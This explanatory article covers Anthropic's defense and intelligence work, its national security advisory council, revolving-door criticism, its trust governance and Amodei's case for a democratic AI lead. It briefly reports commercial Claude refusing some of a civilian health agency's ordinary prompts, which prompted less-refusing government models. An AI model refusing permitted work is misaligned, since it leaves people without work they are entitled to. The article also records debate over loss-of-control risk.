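# The Debate over Anthropic's National Security Work and Its Advisory Council

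## How Anthropic came to work for defense and intelligence agencies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025. The council's eleven members, most of them former US senators or senior officials from defense, intelligence, energy and justice agencies, advise the company on its government work. People argue about the council because it can look like a revolving door, with former officials helping a company sell to the departments they once ran, and because a company founded on worries about AI now supplies the military. Anthropic replies that democracies have to lead in a technology this powerful. Most of the published criticism is about Anthropic's government ties as a whole, which were well established before the council existed, and hardly any is about the council itself.

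### Founding and legal form

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed the industry was not taking safety seriously enough, according to Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety*. The company began with research, testing and policy work, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

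Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. In an ordinary company, stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have strong reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first. Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation balance those interests against a public purpose in the company's charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law permits directors to pursue that purpose but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which describes the remedy it designed.

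The remedy is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five outside trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, it elects one of five directors at first, then two, then a majority of three. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The shares also entitle the Trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business.

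It is doubtful that the Trust restrains defense work much. Anthropic described a right to notice, which is much weaker than a veto, and expected the trustees to attend to extreme events and long-range risks rather than day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. A sale to the Pentagon could fit either description. The company also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. At best, the Trust affects military contracts indirectly, through its choice of directors.

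Anthropic gave the Trust ties to the national security world from the start. The first five trustees included Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization with long-standing defense ties. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined later. Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk, and he later joined the council as well.

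### From a cloud marketplace to classified networks

Anthropic says it began preparing for government work in 2023, when it started building cloud partnerships and pursuing security approvals. It took its first public step in June 2024, when it announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that two of its Claude 3 models were available in Amazon Web Services' marketplace for the US intelligence community and in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud regions for government customers.

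More importantly, Anthropic accepted in that announcement that intelligence agencies would have different contractual terms from its other customers. Its usage policy limits what customers may do with Claude, and Anthropic now wrote exceptions so that selected agencies could use the models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. The policy's bans on weapons work and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. Anthropic's examples were among the milder kinds of intelligence work: combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act.

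Claude reached analysts who handle secrets through a deal with Palantir, not through a marketplace listing. Palantir, a data analytics company, already sold widely to the Pentagon. On 7 November 2024, the two companies announced that Claude 3 and 3.5 models were running inside Palantir's AI Platform, on Amazon's cloud, in an environment accredited at "Impact Level 6".

The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. In the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, Level 2 covers information approved for public release, and Level 4 covers "controlled unclassified information", which is restricted but not secret. Level 5 adds national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to SECRET, one grade below TOP SECRET. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024),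 as reproduced by STIG Viewer, requires Level 6 data to be held on dedicated cloud infrastructure in facilities approved for classified processing. An AI company therefore cannot serve these users from its ordinary data centers and must run a copy of its model inside the closed environment.

Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with Level 6 accreditation, while Anthropic was a young company with little experience selling to the government. Axios observed in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that firms that had already mastered public-sector contracting had a head start as Washington rushed to adopt AI. By going through Palantir, Anthropic benefited from that head start without having to master government contracting itself.

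Futurism soon criticized the deal, which it thought fit poorly with Anthropic's claim to put safety first. It called Palantir an ethically murky company and pointed to Palantir's $480 million Army contract for the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to identify targets. It also asked whether Anthropic was simply after money, as it was trying to raise funds at a rumored $40 billion valuation. Some of this criticism was guilt by association, since the announcement concerned data analysis and document review and did not mention targeting. Futurism's more substantial concern was reliability, since chatbots make things up and lives could depend on their answers in this work.

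### Claude Gov

In early 2025 Anthropic put Thiyagu Ramasamy in charge of its public sector business, as Nextgov reported in *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). By March the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of models available only to national security customers. Anthropic announced the models in June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), saying that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them.

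Anthropic said that the new models understood intelligence and defense documents better, were stronger in languages that matter to national security, and "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The last claim drew the most attention. AI companies train their models to decline requests that look dangerous, and much ordinary defense work, such as a threat assessment or a report on someone else's weapons program, looks dangerous out of context. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had a similar problem in 2025. The commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to get the agency a usable service.

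There is a reasonable case for a model that refuses less. Anthropic said Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no figure for how much less often the model refuses. Fewer refusals also make the other safeguards more important, and those are limited on a classified network.

### What Anthropic can see

An analyst on a classified network uses a contractor's software, such as Palantir's, which sends the analyst's requests to a copy of Claude inside the same closed environment. Palantir's customers used the models to find patterns across large volumes of classified data, according to *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* (Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues, 2026).

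The clearest account of how Anthropic supplies models to the Pentagon is in the lawsuit's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it, partly by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once the model is in service, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. If the customer wants a newer version, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through testing again.

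Anthropic cannot read the prompts sent to Claude Gov. Its commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The remaining safeguards are the model's training and the usage policy, which contractors agree to when they take Claude onto their platforms. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

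Anthropic had an interest in stressing that it could not see how customers used Claude, because the Pentagon was alleging that it could tamper with the model during an operation. But the government offered no evidence to the contrary, and the court treated the point as undisputed. Outside the courtroom, this fact is less comfortable for the company, because it means Anthropic has to learn of a breach from the customer, the contractor or the press.

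### A direct contract, then a council

Anthropic reached several agreements in the summer of 2025. In June, Claude was approved for Impact Levels 4 and 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service, as Anthropic announced in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). The approval allowed Claude to be used for the much larger body of defense work that is sensitive but unclassified. In July, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose research includes nuclear deterrence, extended Claude access to more than 10,000 staff.

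A week later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement" with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon uses this type of contract, which falls outside the usual federal procurement rules, to try out new technology. Anthropic agreed to find places where its models could help, build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data, and advise on how adversaries might use AI.

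The $200 million is the most the Pentagon could spend under the agreement, and the sum it commits at the start can be far smaller. When OpenAI won a contract with the same ceiling that June, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The agreement mattered more to Anthropic as its first direct deal with the Pentagon's AI office, after more than a year of reaching defense users through partners. The early work was modest, and Anthropic later described it as scoping out possible uses, with a prototype to follow.

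In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches. The council followed on 27 August, to help Anthropic find high-impact government uses for its models and deepen its partnerships with the public sector. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, saw it as a way to lock in the company's place in a lucrative market. That seems to fit the timing. By the end of August Anthropic already had a route onto classified networks, a special line of models and a direct Pentagon agreement, so it cannot have needed the council to enter the market, but the advisers could still help it keep and expand the business.

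### The other AI companies

Other AI companies also took military work. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in 2024 but kept its ban on developing weapons, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. It also had a partnership with Anduril, a defense technology startup. OpenAI's Pentagon contract covered "warfighting" as well as office work. The company also planned custom models for national security customers, as The Washington Times reported in *OpenAI scores $200 million contract*.

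Anthropic stood out for how early and how deeply it became involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said that among companies building the most advanced models, Anthropic was the first to put its models on the government's classified networks, the first to put them at the National Laboratories, and the first to provide custom models to national security customers. He was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time and had good reason to emphasize his company's service, but the claim about classified networks has some outside support. Scientific American described Claude as the first large language model inside classified systems "by public accounts", a sensible hedge because secret programs may not be publicly known. Early in 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI were still only on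 the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

When Anthropic launched its national security advisory council, Reuters noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a dedicated council of this kind, although both were increasing their dealings with governments.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon began talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's usage policy with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In December Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, were negotiating the terms by email, but the year ended without an agreement.

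## The council's members and the revolving-door objection

The council was a few months old when those talks stalled, and its purpose was wider than any one contract. Anthropic (2025) announced at the launch that members would find government uses for AI in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, deepen public-sector partnerships, and support industry standards that encourage a "race to the top" in responsible national security work. The overall aim was to help the United States and closely allied democracies keep a lasting technological lead.

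Finding uses and deepening partnerships amount to doing more government business. Setting industry standards is closer to oversight, but it is quite different from checking one company's contracts, which Anthropic did not ask the members to do.

### Who the members are

The table follows the roster in *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, Intelligence Community News' reprint of the announcement. The last column is based on the politicians and administrations each person served.

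| Member | Main former offices | Outside posts in August 2025 | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri; member of the intelligence committee | Boards of Tenet Healthcare and Nightwing, a cyber company; a chairman at HB Strategies | Republican |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA; Treasury under secretary | Lecturer at Yale Law School | Democratic |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS); Trilateral Commission; Anthropic trustee | Republican |
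| Christopher Fonzone | Assistant attorney general; top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence | None listed | Democratic |
| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Chief executive of Wolverine Global | Republican |
| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson; National Security Council | VEON, a telecoms group; US-China commission | Republican |
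| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration; director of Sandia National Laboratories | None listed | Democratic |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer | Hoover Institution; Special Competitive Studies Project; US-China commission | Democratic |
| Dave Luber | Cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency | None listed | Career civil servant |
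| Patrick Shanahan | Acting and deputy secretary of defense | Chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems; boards of Leidos and CAE | Republican |
| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana; chair of the defense appropriations subcommittee | University of Chicago; MSNBC | Democratic |

That makes five Republicans, five Democrats and one career official. The count is rough because Shanahan and Gordon-Hagerty, both Trump appointees, were specialists more than party politicians. Shanahan spent three decades at Boeing, and Gordon-Hagerty built a career in nuclear security.

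Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it pays the members, how often they meet, when they must step aside from a discussion, or whether they can block a contract. An unpaid adviser who attends two dinners a year has a much weaker conflict of interest than one with a large retainer, and the announcement is consistent with both. Anthropic also promised to name more members in the coming months. In March 2026 Fox News still counted Blunt and Hodges among the members.

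### How the revolving door could work

The simplest benefit to a company is access. A serving official is more likely to return a call from a former boss than from a stranger.

Former insiders also understand procurement. Before the Pentagon buys something, officials have to define a need, find money for it, choose a type of contract and approve the product's security. A supplier that hears of the need early can tailor its offer. Few people could explain this process to a young company better than Tester, whose subcommittee oversaw $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending, and Shanahan, who was the Pentagon's second-ranking official before he became acting secretary.

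The revolving door can also affect people who are still in government. If officials see a supplier giving good posts to their predecessors, they may treat it leniently in the hope of getting one too. Nobody has to make an offer or even raise the subject, which makes this effect very hard to prove or rule out.

US revolving-door law mainly restricts former officials' access to the government. Under section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, a former executive branch official may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that the official worked on personally and substantially. For matters that were only under the official's responsibility in the last year of service, the ban lasts two years. Former senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any subject for at least a year, and former senators may not lobby Congress for two.

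Several council members were still under these limits when they joined. Tester left the Senate in January 2025 and could not lobby Congress until January 2027, though the statute did not stop him from calling the Pentagon. Cohen, Fonzone and Hruby also left office in January 2025, so their one-year bans were still running. Shanahan had left the Pentagon in 2019.

Section 207 generally leaves former officials free to advise a company in private about what to offer, whom to approach and how to word a proposal. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018 is stricter for the Pentagon's most senior former officials. It bars them from lobbying the department for one or two years and counts behind-the-scenes support as lobbying. But Anthropic asked its council mostly for private advice, which the law mostly permits, so members could follow every rule and still give the company the advantages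 that critics worry about.

### Members with two roles

Post-employment rules do not fit Hodges and Kuiken well, because both still held public office when they joined the council. They were serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China. The commission's subjects include export controls on advanced AI chips, and Anthropic lobbies for strict controls. Tarun Chhabra, who leads the company's national security policy, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in written testimony in December 2025 that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", meaning the chips that power advanced AI (Chhabra 2025). So two people who advise Congress on export controls were also advising a company that wants strict ones and could gain if the controls hold back Chinese competitors.

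This conflict is structural because the two roles could pull the same person in different directions, however well that person behaves. Misconduct would require an act, such as softening a recommendation to suit Anthropic or passing it confidential material, and none of the critics discussed below alleges one. Agreement between the commissioners and the company on chip controls would be weak evidence of misconduct, since the controls have strong supporters in both parties and the two men may have favored them anyway. A rule requiring them to step aside when the commission discusses chips would remove most of the problem. Anthropic disclosed both commission seats in the announcement but did not mention such a rule.

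Fontaine's roles at Anthropic overlap. He helps the company expand its government work as a council member, and he helps choose its directors as a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Those directors are supposed to hold the company to its mission even when that means losing business. If the board had to decide whether a defense contract went too far, Fontaine might have advised on the contract and would have helped choose some of the directors judging it.

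Like the other trustees, Fontaine has no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic pays trustees only for their time and service. This removes the most obvious financial motive for favoring growth, but does less to limit the influence of his background on his views. Anthropic noted when it announced his appointment that he had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and had served for four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders. The company wanted that background on the trust, and a trustee with his experience may well see risks that others miss, but he is also less likely than most people to think that an AI company should stay out of defense altogether.

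In his third role, Fontaine heads CNAS, whose researchers comment on Anthropic's affairs. At a CNAS panel on 10 March 2026, its executive vice president, Paul Scharre, called the government's treatment of the company "totally inappropriate". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and CNAS fellow (not Patrick Shanahan of the council), thought that shutting Anthropic out was short-sighted. Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump's 'Messy Public Breakup'* (2026) covered the event without mentioning that the head of CNAS was an Anthropic trustee. Scharre and Shanahan may have reached their views without considering Fontaine, and the omission may be the reporter's, but readers would have wanted to know about the connection when deciding how much weight to give the panel.

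### Contacts, hires and the trust

Critics have mostly ignored the council. Jack Poulson, an independent journalist who left Google over its plans for a censored search engine in China, has focused on Anthropic's early dealings with intelligence agencies. *Leaked details of new collaboration between U.S. and Australian intelligence* describes a confidential working paper for a workshop in Canberra in November 2023. The confirmed participants included Michael Sellitto, then Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security, and the CIA's chief technology officer and director of AI. In one session, the CIA's technology chief was to discuss "quick-wins" and obstacles in intelligence analysis with executives from AI companies.

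One of the two hosts was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organization that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt controls. Schmidt had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Kuiken is an adviser to the project, so Anthropic already had ties to people and groups connected with the council two years before forming it. SCSP (2023) publicly announced the meeting as a gathering of intelligence officials, technologists and researchers, though the guest list and discussions stayed private. An agenda cannot show what anyone agreed to, but Poulson's evidence supports the narrower claim that Anthropic had a place in talks with senior CIA officials about seven months before it publicly offered Claude to intelligence agencies.

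The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic's 'AI Safety' Brand* added two of Poulson's later findings. Anthropic had hired Steve Sloss, a longtime Palantir employee, to lead its US government sales, and it had pitched its technology to agencies including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Sloss moved from one supplier to another, so his hiring was not strictly a revolving-door case, although he brought much the same knowledge of the buyers as a former official would. Blunt once chaired an advisory board for the geospatial agency. The magazine did not connect him to the pitch, but a published recusal rule would help in cases like this.

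In Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), published the day the company's shares began trading, Jacob Davis argued that the choice of trustees shows what Anthropic takes humanity's interests to be. His main example was Fontaine, who has ties to CNAS and directs the North American group of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum of officials, executives and academics. Davis took these ties as a sign that Anthropic, the effective altruism movement and the national security establishment are growing closer.

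Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), supports part of this by naming national security as one of four areas of expertise the trust should have. Fontaine's fellow trustee Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026, also has defense ties. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defense and technology, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The other two trustees at that point were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization, and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair.

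Davis's case is weaker on how the trustees have used their power. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and by early October it had filled three of those seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, as loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell is a former Trump administration official, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. They are well connected, but hardly a defense bloc. The trust's power also has limits. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

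Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's career raises a more specific doubt about the trustees' independence. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to go easy on its management. This is the revolving-door objection applied to the company's own governance. He may have been as tough as any other trustee, but outsiders have no way to tell.

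### Hiring from both parties

Trump's allies had nearly the opposite complaint from Poulson and Davis, objecting that Anthropic was hiring Democrats. In March 2026 Katie Miller, the wife of White House adviser Stephen Miller, was among the conservatives who attacked the appointment of Sarah Heck, a former Obama administration official, as head of public policy. Trump had already called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Fox News listed other staff who had worked for Democrats, including one who had served throughout the Biden administration. It also found several Republicans, among them veterans of the George W. Bush and first Trump administrations.

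Amodei had answered this sort of criticism in a statement Anthropic published the previous October. He wrote that every major AI company hires policy experts from both parties, that Anthropic chooses people for their expertise, integrity and competence, and that its advisory council includes senior former Trump officials. The council's roster supports the last claim, since Gordon-Hagerty, Hodges and Shanahan all served in the first Trump administration. Anthropic's rivals also hire from the same pool. In the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl introduced both Chhabra and OpenAI's Sasha Baker as former colleagues.

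Recruiting from both parties is a fair answer to the charge of partisanship, but it does little to answer the revolving-door objection, because a company that wanted access under any government would do the same.

Anthropic's appeal to expertise is more persuasive. Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby both ran the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. They can help a company judge which answers from its models would be dangerous, partly because they know things that no public source contains. But they also know the government's buyers. Anthropic gets both the knowledge and the contacts when it recruits such people, so a member's résumé won't show which the company values more.

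The appointment of James Baker in May 2026 looks more like a search for expertise. Baker directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military and technological trends, from 2015 to 2025. He joined Anthropic as "strategist-in-residence" to lead analysis of how AI affects US institutions and competition with China, according to Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic*. Baker said that people spend too little time on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than their creators expect. He was poorly placed to win the company a contract, because Anthropic was partway through a six-month withdrawal from federal service that Trump had ordered, and the Pentagon had closed Baker's old office before bringing back a smaller version.

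Anthropic's sales managers fit the usual picture of a revolving door better than the council's members do. Joel Meyer, who runs its business with civilian federal agencies, came from the Department of Homeland Security and earlier worked at the National Security Council, according to CSET's *Advisory Board*. In July 2026 Anthropic made Teresa Carlson, a veteran of the federal IT industry, its global head of public sector, as Petersen (2026) reported in *Teresa Carlson Joins Anthropic as Public Sector Head*. Because these managers' daily work is selling to governments, anyone worried about access should probably watch them more closely than the council.

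### The council in the 2026 dispute

A council of former officials might have seemed most useful in February 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hodges defended the company in public, telling Fox News that it was "putting America first". He cited press reports that the military had used Anthropic's tools in Venezuela and Iran, and the revenue the company gave up by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. He said that dropping the company "over vibes" would hand China a win.

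Hodges gave this as his own opinion. Public accounts of the dispute do not seem to record any statement, meeting or mediation by the council as a body. Members may have worked privately, so this is weak evidence that they did nothing. Other former officials were more visible. In October, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director who is not one of the eleven council members, joined former national security officials in urging a federal appeals court to rehear Anthropic's case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

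Three of Anthropic's advisers had served in Trump's first administration, but his second administration still shut the company out. This suggests that well-connected advisers did not give Anthropic much power over the Pentagon. Their contacts may still matter more in an ordinary purchase, where a mid-level official decides and few people are watching, than in a public fight with a president.

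## The argument that democracies must lead in AI

When Anthropic announced the council, it gave the overall aim as a lasting technological lead for the United States and its closest allies. Amodei has explained why a company worried about AI should want such a lead in a series of essays since October 2024. Taken together, they contain an argument with four premises:

1. Powerful AI will give whoever has it a decisive military and economic advantage.
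2. Somebody will build it soon, whatever any one company or country decides.
3. A clear lead for democracies is safer than an autocratic lead, and also safer than parity.
4. Democracies can secure that lead by keeping advanced chips from their rivals and by putting AI to use in their own governments.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has good reason to want democracies to lead in AI, but the premises are not about Anthropic. The case for Anthropic serving defense and intelligence agencies also assumes that the agencies would do worse without it and that the good they do with Claude outweighs the harm. Justifying the council requires assuming, in addition, that former officials are the right people to find uses for the models. Critics have mostly challenged the premises, although these further assumptions are arguably weaker.

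### The entente strategy and chip controls

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about what powerful AI could do for health and prosperity. Amodei was less hopeful about politics. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance easier. His "current guess" at a remedy was an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their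 support (the carrot). Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting this bargain than competing. Amodei wrote that the strategy would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. Anthropic announced its deal with Palantir a month after the essay appeared.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that new models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made US export controls on chips more important. The models came close to the best American ones at a lower cost, which had raised doubts about the controls. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model was to be expected, and companies spend the savings on training better ones. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would still take millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly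 had about 50,000, worth around $1 billion. A buyer can hide a purchase of that size, but would struggle to hide one ten or a hundred times larger.

Amodei therefore expected the balance of power to depend on whether China got millions of chips. If it did, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both the United States and China, and China might then pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. Without them, the world would be unipolar for at least a while, and the United States and its allies might make their lead last, because AI can help to build better AI. He added in a footnote that the goal was to prevent military dominance, and that everyone should share in the benefits for science and medicine. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he suggested letting Chinese drug researchers rent time on a model while blocking requests about weapons.

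### Limits on democracies

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) showed that Amodei worried about more than autocracies, which was less clear from the first two essays. Among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, he put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, and he also listed AI companies. Repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and some of them refuse. With AI it would need very few, so it could get around the safeguards that keep an army from turning on its own citizens.

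He argued that democracies may use AI for any kind of national defense, unless doing so "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considered domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He found fully autonomous weapons harder to judge because they could help defend Ukraine or Taiwan, so he asked for great caution and safeguards. He mainly feared that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The red lines in Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon also concern surveillance and autonomous weapons.

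Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the first, the US tightens its chip controls, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, loopholes in the controls stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap, adequate systems abroad. The second scenario matters for Anthropic's business because it implies that better models are not enough and that governments also have to use them.

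In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. He also described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules, and help defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefenses and intelligence. In 2024 he had given the coalition the task of beating autocracies, but now its members would also have to meet conditions themselves, including rejecting AI-powered repression at home. For the United States, he proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending the purchase of Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis.

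### Why Anthropic in particular

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies can answer threats from autocracies only by matching and outclassing them militarily. He gave this as the reason Anthropic considers it important to provide AI to defense and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied democracies.

That argument is a reason for some company to supply the agencies, but not necessarily Anthropic. Anthropic's main American rivals had similar agreements by July 2025, so the Pentagon would have had advanced models anyway, though perhaps later or with fewer features for classified work. The better argument for Anthropic's involvement is that it might insist on limits that a rival would not. But the company cannot see how analysts use Claude on classified networks, so those limits depend heavily on the customer's good faith.

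The council does little to strengthen this part of the argument. Fontaine, one of its members, commented on drafts of both 2026 essays, according to Amodei's acknowledgments. Two others sit on the commission that advises Congress about China. All three know the subject well, and it is not improper for a chief executive to ask one of them to read a draft, but they are unlikely to tell Anthropic that the premise of a contest with China is mistaken.

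### Whether a lead in AI brings dominance

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals, logistics and allies, and Bauschard asked how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. Amodei's account of a bipolar world supports Bauschard to some extent, because it implies that AI is not the only thing that matters. In that account, China's industrial base could help it pull ahead when the two sides have equal AI.

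Anthropic replies that AI speeds up progress in other fields, including semiconductors and advanced materials. The best evidence so far comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. An attacker who had such a model first could have used the same bugs to break in. Even a lead of some months can therefore matter a good deal in one field, though the advantage is far smaller than that of Marines over swordsmen.

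Bauschard also asked how China would react if the United States came close to an overwhelming advantage. A government that expects to be permanently inferior has a reason to act early, through theft, sabotage or force. Amodei's offer to share the benefits should reduce that danger, but the 2024 version required adversaries to give up competing with democracies, and Beijing might not see much difference between accepting that and losing.

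### Whether countries could slow down together

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and that autocracies would continue even if every democracy held back. He saw no way to persuade autocracies to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal.

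This is a forecast about negotiations that governments have hardly tried. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the United States to use talks with China planned for September 2026 to discuss the loss of control over AI models and ways to moderate the speed of development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought it would be more foolish not to try than to try.

Amodei's position has changed. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that people who want a pause should first produce compelling evidence of danger, since only that might bring two rival powers to agree. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 he signed a joint statement by employees of several AI companies, which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their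 models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing so quickly since the summer. He still did not want to leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but the argument that somebody will build it anyway is a weaker reason to hurry once the person making it accepts that the pace is partly a choice.

### Whether a democratic lead is safer

The physicist Max Tegmark objects that a race ends in loss of control. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* he called the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. If nobody can control the AI that the winner builds, it matters little which country wins. Bauschard found a related tension in Amodei's position, which assumes that the United States will still control AI powerful enough to make factories and armies secondary.

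Amodei answered this kind of objection in the ChinaTalk interview. He thought a neck-and-neck race was the most dangerous situation, because neither side could be careful without falling behind, and American opponents of AI safety laws could always reply that China would jump ahead. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. No law binds both Washington and Beijing in the way that a single law can bind all US companies.

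He conceded that a country that gets ahead by speeding up has less time for care. He found export controls attractive because they widen the gap by holding a rival back, which doesn't reduce that time. Tegmark's objection is therefore much stronger against the part of the entente strategy in which democracies scale quickly than against chip controls. It also has force if the leader never uses its lead to work on safety, and commercial pressure gives companies a reason not to.

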